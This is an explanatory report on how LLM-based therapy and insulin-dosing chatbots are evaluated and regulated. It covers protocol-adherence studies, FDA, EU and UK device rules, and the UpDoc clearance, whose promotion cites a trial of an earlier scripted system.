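Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller (2024), in *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents*, tested a design between a flowchart and a prompted session. Their script divides a therapy conversation into eight sections and states which may follow which, but the LLM decides when a section is complete and which one comes next. One version made both decisions and wrote the reply in a single LLM call per turn, and the other used a separate call for each of these three tasks. The researchers generated 50 conversations with each version, using another LLM to play the patients.

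The single-call version chose a next section that the script allowed 86.8% of the time, and the version with separate calls did so 94.2% of the time. Both were much worse at judging when a section was complete. When they declared one complete, a stronger LLM that checked the transcripts agreed with the single-call version only 45.5% of the time and with the separate-call version only 35.7%. The problem is probably less serious than it looks, because Wasenmüller and colleagues checked the disputed cases and found mostly small lapses, such as not asking whether the patient had more questions, and no clear failures.

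The forbidden moves are more worrying. In more than 80% of them, the model went straight from choosing a CBT exercise to ending the session, almost always because the simulated patient disliked the exercises or wanted to stop. Real patients with depression may well react the same way. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But a better model in the same design could still make the same move.

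### What "constrained by the protocol" means

A developer can say "the model is constrained by the protocol" of both a flowchart and a prompted session. With a flowchart, the next step is

s′ = f(s, r)

where s is the current step, r is the recorded answer and f is a fixed table. The LLM can influence r and the wording of the messages, but it can't change f. Once the software has recorded a temperature above 38°C, the chance that it moves to any step except "seek help" is zero, however strongly the patient objects.

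In a prompted session, the LLM draws its reply from a probability distribution,

P(reply | protocol, conversation)

The patient's objection is part of the conversation, so it affects the reply too. Even if a departure from the protocol is rare at any one step, it is more likely over a whole session. If an LLM follows each step with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes a 20-step session without a departure only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

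Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2024) give some idea of the practical difference in *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*. They had 43 people talk to four chatbots that encourage exercise, and counted how many of the experts' scripted questions each one asked. A fully scripted chatbot asked 98.81% of them. GPT-4o asked 96.42% when the software offered it only the valid next branches, and 70.24% when the team instead trained it on the scripts. It asked 12.62% when given only a topic and a description of it, which is unsurprising because it had never received the questions. None of the four had the whole script in its prompt, so the study doesn't directly measure that setup.

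The same study shows why developers don't just keep the script. Participants rated the scripted chatbot's empathy at 2.53 out of 5, against 3.07 for the LLM that had to follow the branches. Having an LLM follow a flowchart may therefore be a good compromise for many products, but the flowchart guarantees only what follows from the recorded answer. If the LLM records a patient's answer of "38.4" as "no", the flowchart will lead the patient to the wrong advice.

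### One product can use several arrangements

*Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* (Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for people recovering from addiction that was first rule-based and later used an LLM. In the first version, patients pressed buttons or typed phrases that the software matched to keywords. The eight patients who tried it gave it an average usability score of 93 out of 100, above the usual benchmark of 68.

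The LLM version has no buttons and adds functions such as rehearsing a conversation with a doctor before an appointment, so the score of 93 applies only to the interface it replaced. When the paper came out, only experts had tested the LLM version, although a pilot with patients was under way.

In the new version, an LLM first sorts each message by risk. A risky message gets a safety notice with scripted details of how to reach a human, which is close to the first arrangement. An ambiguous one gets a clarifying question. Everything else goes to a second LLM router, which passes it to one of several prompts for tasks such as general chat or finding local services. These conversations are closer to the fifth arrangement. Although the details in Suzy's safety notices are scripted, an assessor still needs to know how well the LLM decides who gets the notices.

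At first a single router did all the sorting, but its safety decisions didn't match the experts' judgments well enough. The team then trained a separate safety model on the judgments of four experts, who each reviewed 50 messages and decided which ones called for the safety notice. Each expert had a different 50, so we can't tell from their answers how often two of them would have agreed. Comulada and colleagues report that the experts varied in how much risk they would tolerate, so some of the model's training may reflect which expert reviewed which message.

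### Questions to put to the developer

- **Where does the product call an LLM, and what can each call change?** Ask for a diagram that shows every call. The chatbot in Seoul uses its LLM to choose a protocol, interpret answers, word messages and answer questions outside the protocols.
- **What keeps track of the patient's place in the protocol?** If the only record is the conversation itself, the LLM is running the session, even if the prompt contains a flowchart.
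- **What happens when the LLM is unsure, and how often is it unsure?** Lyu and colleagues' guardrail assumed the worst about any fact it couldn't determine and blocked 80 of 500 replies. Ignoring those facts would have cut that to 24, and sending every such case to a person would have meant 431 reviews.
- **Can a message in the question box start the protocol?** Type an urgent symptom there and see what happens.
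- **Which words always reach the patient unchanged?** The list should include emergency numbers, doses and instructions to seek help.
- **Did anyone test the whole product, or only its parts?** Ask which version the patients used and which version only experts saw.
- **Who can switch on a generative feature, and whom must they tell first?** Ask to see this in the contract, since Cass and the charity disagreed about what theirs allowed.

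## Check whether regulators treat the result as a new product

The law may let a developer sell the LLM version without going back to a regulator even if patients would do worse on it than on the version in the trial. It may also require a new review even if patients would do just as well. Some legal tests depend on whether the change could affect patients. Others depend on what the developer claims the product is for, and a product can pass those without anyone comparing the two versions.

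Suppose the FDA has cleared a prescription app that gives adults with depression scripted CBT lessons alongside their usual care. The app's maker now wants an LLM to run the lessons.

### Wellness products escape the tests

The tests apply only to medical devices. In the US, software is a device if the company intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and regulators judge that intention largely from the company's claims. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and the FDA generally leaves other low-risk wellness products alone. The company might therefore avoid review by selling the app as help with everyday stress, without changing the lessons or the LLM.

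The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, heard both sides of this question in November 2025. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the psychologist Thomas Hull spoke for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot for stress and relationship problems. Hull argued that such products can stay low risk under existing guidance. Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they should use it together with professional care. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, objected that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her objection is hard to answer, because a product can qualify for the exemption through its label even if some of the people using it are at high risk.

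If a company calls its app a wellness product but also advertises an earlier trial in which the app reduced depression, it is making a treatment claim, which may make the app a medical device. An assessor who finds both statements on the company's website should ask the company which one it stands by. The wellness exemption is not evidence of safety, because it means the FDA hasn't reviewed the app.

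### When a change requires a new US filing

Most moderate-risk devices in the US reach the market through a 510(k), a filing in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the company must file again before it sells a changed version if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in intended use. Adding an LLM therefore requires a new filing if it might plausibly make a significant difference to safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, even if nobody has shown that it makes patients worse.

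The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes breaks this down into questions. A company generally doesn't need to file if the change only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the device to its cleared specification. It generally does if the change

- creates a new way for serious harm to happen, or alters an existing one, and the cleared version has no effective control for it;
- requires a new or altered safeguard against serious harm; or
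- could significantly affect the clinical functions or performance on which the intended use depends.

An LLM that runs the lessons almost certainly requires a new filing. It could write a sentence that encourages self-harm, which the script could not, and any competent developer would add a guardrail to catch it. The need to file is less clear if the LLM only sorts patients' messages into the old categories and people still write every reply. The company may reasonably decide not to file if the worst result of a misread message is a lesson on sleep instead of one on worry, but it should file if one of the categories is suicidal intent.

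The company makes this decision itself and keeps a record of its reasons, which the FDA may see only at an inspection. An assessor can ask for this record. The record should compare the new software with the version the FDA last cleared, not with the previous release. A company might have the LLM sort messages in spring, reword replies in summer and run whole sessions by winter, and each step could look minor next to the one before.

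Many of the chatbots in published trials never had regulatory clearance. The FDA had not authorised Woebot for sale as a treatment, for example, so an LLM version could not rely on an earlier clearance. The developer of such a product would need to work out what a first filing requires.

### How the FDA compares an LLM with a script

In a 510(k), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ only if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Under FDA guidance, a question is different if it did not apply to the predicate and poses a significant concern for the new device.

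"How often does it invent harmful advice?" looks like such a question for the depression app, because a script can't invent anything. If the FDA agreed, the 510(k) would fail however good the data were. The company would then need to go through either De Novo, the route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, or full premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices. But the FDA has cleared UpDoc, an insulin-dosing device in which a conversational model has a limited role, so it does not treat every use of such a model this way.

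In a 510(k) review, the FDA compares the new device with a predicate, which may be another company's app with its own trial and comparator. Clearance therefore doesn't establish whether the company's own old trial still applies.

The FDA's special controls for therapy software address the scientific question much more directly. Special controls are requirements that the FDA sets for one type of device. Those in 21 CFR 882.5801 cover prescription software that delivers behavioural therapy for a psychiatric condition alongside clinician-supervised care. The FDA created this category in 2017 when it authorised reSET, an app for substance use disorder. A company must supply clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the condition and "validate the model of behavioral therapy as implemented by the device".

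That wording separates the protocol from its delivery. Older CBT trials can meet the first requirement for the LLM app, because CBT for depression is the same therapy however it is delivered, but not the second, because the LLM is a new implementation. The regulation does not specify a trial design or size. At the November meeting, however, the FDA's Pamela Scott listed well-controlled clinical trials among the controls for existing non-AI therapy software, and there seems little reason to require less of an LLM.

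The category also excludes an LLM therapist for people who have no clinician, because labels must warn that the software is not a standalone therapy. Such a product would need its own classification.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted from trials

The FDA asked its advisory committee to consider a hypothetical standalone LLM therapist. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes it as a prescription device for people aged 22 and over with major depressive disorder who were not in therapy and would use it alone at home. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

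The committee wanted stronger comparators than a waiting list, though the 24-hour summary records only that waiting lists "may not be ideal". It also wanted few exclusions, so that trial participants resemble the people who will use the device, and staged testing that begins under a clinician's oversight. Members did not consider PHQ-9 depression scores enough, and also asked for measures of daily functioning and the false-negative rate for safety events, which is how often the device misses a patient in danger.

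That last figure is hard to get from an ordinary trial because few participants are in danger during it. If nine participants mention suicidal plans and the device responds correctly to all nine, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 28%. A developer who reports "no missed crises" should therefore also report how many crises occurred in the trial.

Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the committee that experts should monitor the fidelity of the dialogue during trials and that any new therapeutic strategy that emerges needs its own trial. An LLM could easily produce a new strategy, such as helping patients interpret their dreams. The CBT trials don't support that part of the conversation, even if patients like it.

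Other speakers disagreed about how much to require before sale. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the LLM chatbot Therabot, warned against rigid rules tied to one diagnosis. He wanted developers to keep testing their own products as the models change, and the FDA to audit how they do it. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted companies to deal with changes in the model's behaviour before authorisation. He feared that a company could later use the authorisation as a defence against patients it had harmed.

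The committee was more cautious about sales without a prescription. It would consider them only for people with mild cases who already had a diagnosis, and it wanted evidence as strong as it wanted for supervised use. For children, it wanted large controlled trials involving specialists in child mental health.

This advice does not bind the FDA. The imaginary device had no earlier scripted version, so neither summary includes a view on how far an older trial could substitute for a new one. Still, Woebot's 2017 trial would not have met the committee's standard even for the scripted version, because it did not measure daily functioning.

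### The August 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published a broader set of ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covering all devices that use generative AI. On the paper's web page, the agency states that the paper is not guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Developers and assessors can't cite the paper as a rule, but it is the best available guide to the agency's thinking.

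The paper rates each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. The four levels of independence are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Explaining what a catheter is for puts a chatbot near the bottom of both scales. It ranks higher on both when it tells a chemotherapy patient with a fever whether to go to hospital, because it is directing her to act and a mistake could kill her.

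A scripted product has a fixed place on this grid because a reviewer can read its lines and see how directive they are, but an LLM's place can change during a conversation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA raises this problem for multi-turn systems, which may begin with general information and become steadily more directive. The agency is also considering whether to treat products for patients as riskier than those for clinicians, since patients may be less able to spot a bad answer. Patients already used the scripted depression app, so switching to an LLM would not change that factor. But the LLM could gradually start telling them what to do, which would raise the app's risk even if its intended use stayed the same.

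For evidence before sale, the paper proposes a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how the medical profession trains and tests doctors. According to the law firm WSGR, it has two parts. The first is benchmarking, in which the developer runs the device on defined tests of three things: whether it avoids dangerous behaviour, whether it can do its clinical task, and whether it still can across the range of conditions it will meet. The second is clinical confirmation, which checks the device with real users or in realistic conditions. This could mean

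- running the device on patient inputs collected earlier;
- "shadow deployment", in which it runs alongside real care but nobody acts on its outputs;
- conversations with actors or other stand-ins for patients;
- independent clinicians' ratings of its outputs; or
- a prospective study, such as a randomised trial.

The developer would have to assess the finished device as patients will use it, including its prompts, guardrails and interface. A good score for the underlying general LLM would not be enough. The same reasoning counts against relying on a trial of the old script.

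Old patient inputs are also of limited use for comparing the LLM with the scripted app. Giese (2026), in *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, explains that replaying them fails for interactive devices because each reply affects what the patient types next. If a company runs its old transcripts through the LLM, it can fairly compare the LLM's first reply with the script's, but by the third reply, the patient in the transcript is answering something the LLM never wrote.

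The paper could conflict with the committee's advice on the choice of comparator. WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether it should sometimes judge a device against the care people would otherwise get, which may be none. That is a sensible way to decide whether a device is better than nothing for people on a long waiting list. But a developer could use it to bring back the weak comparators that the committee wanted to drop, and a trial with a weak comparator wouldn't show whether the LLM matches the script it replaced.

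### Objections to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest American business federation, supports the two axes in principle but objects that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them, so two companies could describe similar products differently and face different demands. The Chamber wants worked examples and opposes treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares someone for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose today, whoever uses it.

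The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather companies test each task separately and report where the device fails. This seems right for a product that follows a protocol. A doctor who passes an exam on fever can probably be trusted with related problems, but an LLM that handles the fever protocol well may still stop following it when a patient has no thermometer.

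Lenz (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Lenz sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially new names for verification and validation, which device companies already do. The paper doesn't explain how to write requirements for a variable output. For the depression app, someone has to decide in advance which replies to "Don't eat" are acceptable, and how many unacceptable replies in a thousand are too many. Without those decisions, a developer can run every test on the FDA's list and still not know whether the device has passed.

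Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper also doesn't settle which products are devices, how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be accountable for the tools' safety and performance. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

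The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade-off in guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to follow through. Formal policy could be years away. Covington draws a comparison with the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a 2019 discussion paper and produced its key guidance only years later. Until the FDA adopts a new policy, the existing rules on changed devices, predicates and special controls apply.

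### Sale before authorisation

Under the *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA can agree not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while a company collects data on patients. The pilot is open to US manufacturers whose devices support clinician-supervised outpatient care for certain conditions, including depression and anxiety. It covers only care under a Medicare payment model called ACCESS. A company that offers the same device for the same purpose outside that model still needs authorisation, and the FDA expects every company in the pilot to apply for it eventually.

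Giese reports that four companies were taking part by September 2026. One of them, Limbic, makes Unpacked, an LLM-based product that gives people with depression structured CBT in scheduled twenty-minute phone calls. Software around the LLM screens what the patient says and checks each reply before the patient hears it. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient and receive safety alerts in real time. The product is not for people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders, or for frail patients over 80.

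For its TEMPO pilot, the FDA looks for data that a device is adequately safe and functions as designed, and for "a reasonable expectation that the device could provide patient benefit". Giese, whose consultancy helps companies with FDA submissions, infers that the agency has found enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market, but the pilot's terms suggest a lower standard. Admission is therefore not a finding that the device works, and a developer who presents it as one overstates it.

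Limbic does have evidence about the LLM product. In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human CBT therapist, an LLM alone, or the same LLM inside Limbic's software. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the transcripts on a standard scale of CBT skill. The combined system averaged 4.5, against 3.2 for the LLM alone, and also scored higher than the human therapists. Giese acknowledges that the ratings measure how well each session followed good practice, not whether anyone recovered, and that the volunteers had single sessions instead of a course of treatment. The study is therefore good evidence that the system follows good CBT practice, but only indirect evidence that it helps patients.

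The pilot should help to fill that gap, since patients will use the device for longer and the company must report their outcomes. Limbic's exclusions make the pilot safer, but the committee wanted few exclusions, and good results would not apply to the people left out.

### The European Union

The EU's legal test most closely resembles the scientific question. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer may support a new device with clinical data from another if the two are equivalent, meaning so similar in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics that there would be "no clinically significant difference" in safety and clinical performance. This is close to VanderWeele and Hernan's condition that each patient would fare the same with either version, although a regulator will judge equivalence from the devices' features and from data on groups of patients.

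The Regulation lists software algorithms among the technical characteristics. Official guidance, MDCG 2020-5, explains how to compare them. The manufacturer has to compare the algorithms' functional principle, clinical performance and intended purpose, but doesn't have to show that the code matches.

The old depression app and its LLM version have the same intended purpose, but a decision tree and an LLM work on different principles, and whether the two versions perform equally well clinically is in dispute. A claim of equivalence will therefore be hard to sustain if the LLM runs the session. It is more plausible if the LLM only interprets messages and the same tree still selects the same prewritten lines, provided the manufacturer can show that the LLM interprets them at least as well as the old classifier did. The manufacturer can't combine evidence for the CBT lessons from one product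 with evidence for the conversation from another, because each device it relies on must be fully equivalent.

The old trials still have some value if the LLM version fails this test. Separate EU guidance on software, MDCG 2020-1, divides clinical evidence into three parts: whether the software's output has a sound clinical link to the condition, whether the software produces that output correctly, and whether it achieves the intended clinical result in use. Published CBT trials can support the first part for an LLM version, but the company needs data from that version for the other two.

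The EU has a different rule for devices that companies put on the market under its older directives. They may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, as long as their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. The guidance on that rule lists a changed algorithm as a change that can be significant, so replacing the script with an LLM would probably end the grace period and require the company to certify the app under the current Regulation. If a device has a current certificate, the company must tell the notified body, the independent organisation that issued it, about substantial changes before making them. These rules determine whether a device needs another review, but not whether the earlier results still apply to it.

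The EU's AI Act adds duties separate from those in the device rules. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as a pure decision tree, so moving to an LLM can bring a product under the Act for the first time. An AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if the device rules require a notified body to assess it. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The requirement to show clinical benefit comes from the device rules, so meeting the Act's duties does not show that a chatbot treats depression.

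### The United Kingdom

In 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that an LLM developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. A company that builds a depression treatment on another firm's LLM therefore can't avoid medical device rules by arguing that the underlying model is general-purpose.

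Under the MHRA's 2025 guidance on digital mental health products, whether software counts as a medical device depends on what it does as well as what the company claims. A simple digital version of a self-help leaflet may fall outside the device rules, while software that tailors treatment more closely to the person may fall within them. Replacing fixed pages with an LLM could therefore change a product's legal status even if the company's claims stay the same.

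The requirements that come with that status are often less demanding. The UK's device regulations date from 2002 and derive from older EU directives, which put much standalone software in class I, the lowest risk class. The manufacturer of a class I device needs clinical evidence, but it declares its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the evidence before sale. Since June 2025, stricter rules have also required the manufacturer to monitor the device in use and report serious incidents. If an LLM therapy app is registered in Britain as a class I device, it is quite possible that nobody outside the company has checked whether the trials in its file tested the LLM or the script.

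## How an insulin-dosing app with a conversational model was cleared

UpDoc is a prescription app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Patients can speak or type to it in ordinary language. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281) without a trial of whether patients do better on it. Its maker, a Californian company also called UpDoc, announced the clearance six months later and described the app as the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026).

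The app automates titration, which means adjusting a dose in small steps until it works. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, and too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can make a person shaky and confused and, in severe cases, unconscious. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors typically adjust doses at clinic visits three to six months apart, and that most patients on insulin take a dose that doesn't control their glucose.

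### How the app sets a dose

A clinician first fills in a treatment plan on a website, choosing the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for changing the dose. The plan also covers what the patient should do about high or low readings and particular symptoms. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin they took. They can type or say this, or let a connected meter send the readings.

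The app's Conversation Service talks to the patient, and a separate Clinical Service produces the dose instructions. According to the company's summary of its filing, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, these instructions depend solely on the clinician's protocol. The law firm Steptoe writes in *The Weekly Inference* that the LLM handles the conversation and a deterministic algorithm handles the dosing. The patient therefore gets the same dose whenever the software records the same inputs.

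The app doesn't try to diagnose symptoms. If the patient reports one that the clinician's plan covers, the app follows the plan, which may change the dose or lock the app. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the app always locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This rule is crude, since even a sore knee could presumably trigger a lock, but it stops the app from raising the insulin dose of someone with a new and unexplained symptom.

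By default, no single adjustment can change the dose by more than 20%, though the clinician can set a different limit. Increases come every three to ten days, depending on the insulin, while decreases can come daily. Repeated decreases prompt the clinician to review the case.

### What the FDA relied on

The company chose d-Nav, an insulin-dosing app from US-based Hygieia, as its predicate. Both apps calculate the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, but d-Nav's patients enter their readings on a keypad or send them from a linked meter. UpDoc added voice and chat, symptom reports and the lock. Eighty-five days after receiving the filing, the FDA accepted that the two were substantially equivalent.

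The clinical studies section of the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reads only "Not applicable". The agency relied instead on usability studies and software documentation. In the usability studies, clinicians who treat diabetes and patients with varying experience of technology performed the app's critical tasks, and the FDA was satisfied that they could do so without dangerous mistakes. The documentation covered the software's requirements, tests, risks and cybersecurity.

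Neither public document gives the number of participants, the errors they made, or how often the voice and chat interface recorded a reading correctly. The company may well have measured the interface's accuracy, since the public summaries condense a much longer file, and a hospital considering the app should ask for the result.

Hygieia had taken the same route. Its filing, republished by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, also rests on software and usability testing, and compares d-Nav with My Insulin Doser, an older calculator that could run on a Palm Pilot. A randomised trial of d-Nav came out in *The Lancet* a few weeks after that clearance. It had 181 patients, according to Muoio's *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance*. Healio's *Insulin dosing system associated with 1% HbA1c reduction in type 2 diabetes* (2019) reports that over six months, d-Nav users'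 HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over roughly three months, fell by 1 percentage point, 0.7 points more than in patients who had support from health professionals alone.

That result doesn't apply to UpDoc, because the trial tested Hygieia's own dosing algorithm on a hand-held device, while UpDoc applies whatever rule the clinician enters. People also did part of the work in the d-Nav service. *Impact of a Novel Insulin Management Service on Non-insulin Pharmaceutical Expenses* describes a clinical team that trained patients and supervised them afterwards.

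The FDA commonly clears software of this kind without a trial. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA had links to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated three of them on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

### The language model is the company's description

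Neither FDA document mentions a language model. Fox's *UpDoc to develop conversational, assistant-directed AI providers* reported in January 2024 that the company was using several, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, but that was almost two years before the clearance. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the public record identifies no model, version or prompt. Innolitics also wasn't sure whether the June announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. Two law firms, Steptoe and McGuireWoods (in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*), link the announcement to the December clearance, which is the likelier reading.

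An outsider therefore can't tell how much the LLM does. It may only turn speech into records, while the app displays the dose in fixed text. But if the LLM also writes the instruction, it could turn a correct dose of 22 units into "take 22 more units". A hospital should find out which design it is buying.

It should also check which functions the clearance covers. The FDA cleared insulin instructions for type 2 diabetes, but the company's June announcement described a platform that adjusts medications, helps with laboratory orders and coordinates care teams. The announcement named Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health among the first places to deploy the platform. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead the development of an autonomous clinical AI system, which the December clearance doesn't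 cover.

### How one misheard reading can raise a dose

Fixed dosing rules remove the risk that an LLM will invent a dose. According to Innolitics, the main remaining risk is that the model will fail to "extract and route the right facts" before the rules calculate the dose.

Suppose a clinician sets the rule "add 2 units if the three-day mean exceeds 130 mg/dL" (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood). A patient reports morning readings of 112, 118 and 115, but on the second day the software transcribes "one eighteen" as "one eighty".

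| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Mean | Dose change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the patient said | 112 | 118 | 115 | 115 | None |
| What the software recorded | 112 | 180 | 115 | 136 | Add 2 units |

The dosing code has followed the clinician's instructions exactly, and a tester who gave it the recorded numbers would find no error. But the patient's glucose was already on target, and the extra insulin could push it too low.

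The app's other safeguards may not help. If the patient was taking 20 units, an extra 2 is a 10% rise, well inside the default limit. The lock also depends on the conversation, because it protects a patient who says "I've been a bit wobbly" only if the software records a symptom. Recording a reading of 60 as 160 would be a worse mistake, because the patient should be eating something sweet and the app would have no reason to tell them so.

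Most errors would do less damage. With the other two readings at 112 and 115, the app would have to record the middle one as above 163 before it changed the dose, so recording 118 as 128 would make no difference. Later low readings would also lead the app to lower the dose, though perhaps not before the patient had low blood sugar overnight. The app could guard against these errors by reading each number back to the patient for confirmation or by taking readings straight from the meter. UpDoc supports connected meters, but the public documents don't show whether it reads spoken numbers back.

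### The changes the FDA approved in advance

Along with the app, the FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that the company may make without a new filing if they pass agreed tests. The decision summary promises six categories of change but lists five, and the company's own summary also has five:

- default settings and clinical definitions, such as what counts as a symptom of hypoglycaemia;
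- the insulin products that the app supports;
- dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting;
- the user interface, including new languages;
- new ways of entering data.

Every change made under the plan must keep the dosing logic deterministic and the core clinical decisions unchanged, so the company can't use the plan to let an LLM choose doses. Data imported from a new source must exactly match manually entered values, and the updated software must pass all its automated tests.

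These conditions protect the calculation better than its inputs. For example, the plan lets the company change how many readings go into an average. If the rule used seven readings, and one was misheard as 180 while the other six averaged 115, the mean would be only 124 and the dose would stay the same. If the company cut the number to three, the same mistake could raise the dose, even though the logic would still be deterministic.

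The plan treats adding Spanish and Mandarin as an interface improvement, like changing colours and icons, but a model that records spoken English numbers correctly may do worse in Mandarin. The plan requires usability evaluations in proportion to the risk. These could reveal the problem if testers speak to the app instead of tapping it. None of the plan's five categories explicitly covers replacing the LLM.

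### The Stanford trial tested a scripted assistant

Sharif Vakili and Ashwin Nayak, the two lead researchers on a randomised trial, later started UpDoc, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The company's announcement presents its platform as following from that trial.

At four Stanford primary care clinics in 2021 and 2022, Nayak and colleagues recruited adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. A computer randomised 39 people, and 32 completed enrolment, 16 in each group. One group received a smart speaker with a program built on Amazon's Alexa. In a daily conversation of about two minutes, they reported their fasting glucose and recent insulin use, and the program gave them their dose under a protocol their clinician had selected. The other group received their usual care, plus a speaker that reminded them to fill in an online log.

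After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people using the voice program had reached their glucose target, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. The median time to the right dose was 15 days with the program and more than 56 days in usual care, where fewer than half the group reached it before the trial ended. Average fasting glucose fell by 46 mg/dL with the program and rose by 23 mg/dL in usual care. Recorded adherence to insulin was 83% with the program and 50% in usual care.

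These differences are large for so small a trial, but some are less certain than they appear. Patients reported most of the data themselves, and a gap in the log could mean that someone had skipped their insulin or just hadn't logged it. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the worsening in the usual-care group may have exaggerated the benefit. They also didn't compare the program with a silent app using the same dosing rules, so the trial can't show how much the voice contributed.

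The voice group had 11 episodes of mild hypoglycaemia and the usual-care group had 10. Nobody had a severe episode, but with 16 users, the true rate of severe hypoglycaemia over eight weeks could still be as high as 17%.

The program didn't use an LLM. Nayak and colleagues describe it as "rules based and deterministic" and mention LLMs only as a recent advance that might make later versions more engaging. The trial ended in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

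Publicity for UpDoc tends to leave out this distinction. In Fox's 2024 article, the company describes its LLM-powered technology as "Validated at Stanford Medicine". *Augmenting clinical care*, a page by the investor Pear VC, advertises a 65% increase in medication adherence and a threefold improvement in disease measures. These figures match the trial's results of 83% versus 50% for adherence and 13 patients versus 4 for disease measures. The trade publication Digital Health Insights reported the clearance and then cited the 2023 paper as a finding about "the technology".

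Part of the trial's evidence still applies. The dosing followed published guidelines, and patients in the voice group had an average of 7.3 automated adjustments, compared with 1.6 adjustments in usual care. The more frequent adjustments probably explain much of the benefit, so there is good reason to expect a similar effect from UpDoc if it runs similar rules on correct readings. The trial doesn't show whether UpDoc gets correct readings, because an LLM may make different mistakes from Alexa's fixed dialogue.

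The benefit could also shrink if patients checked in less often. The trial's program adjusted doses only for people who kept up their logs, and those who reached their target checked in on 54 of the 56 days. If an LLM turned the two-minute check-in into a ten-minute chat, some patients might stop checking in, and they would get fewer dose adjustments even if the software recorded every number correctly.

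### What the precedent supports

The case shows that a company can put a conversational interface on a dose calculator and get it cleared through a 510(k) without a new clinical trial. Innolitics thinks the FDA allowed this because the use was narrow and the clinical decisions stayed within limits set by a clinician. McGuireWoods thinks other developers may be able to take the same route, depending on what their products do. But the FDA hasn't published its reasoning about the LLM, so another developer can't cite the clearance to show how well such a model must perform.

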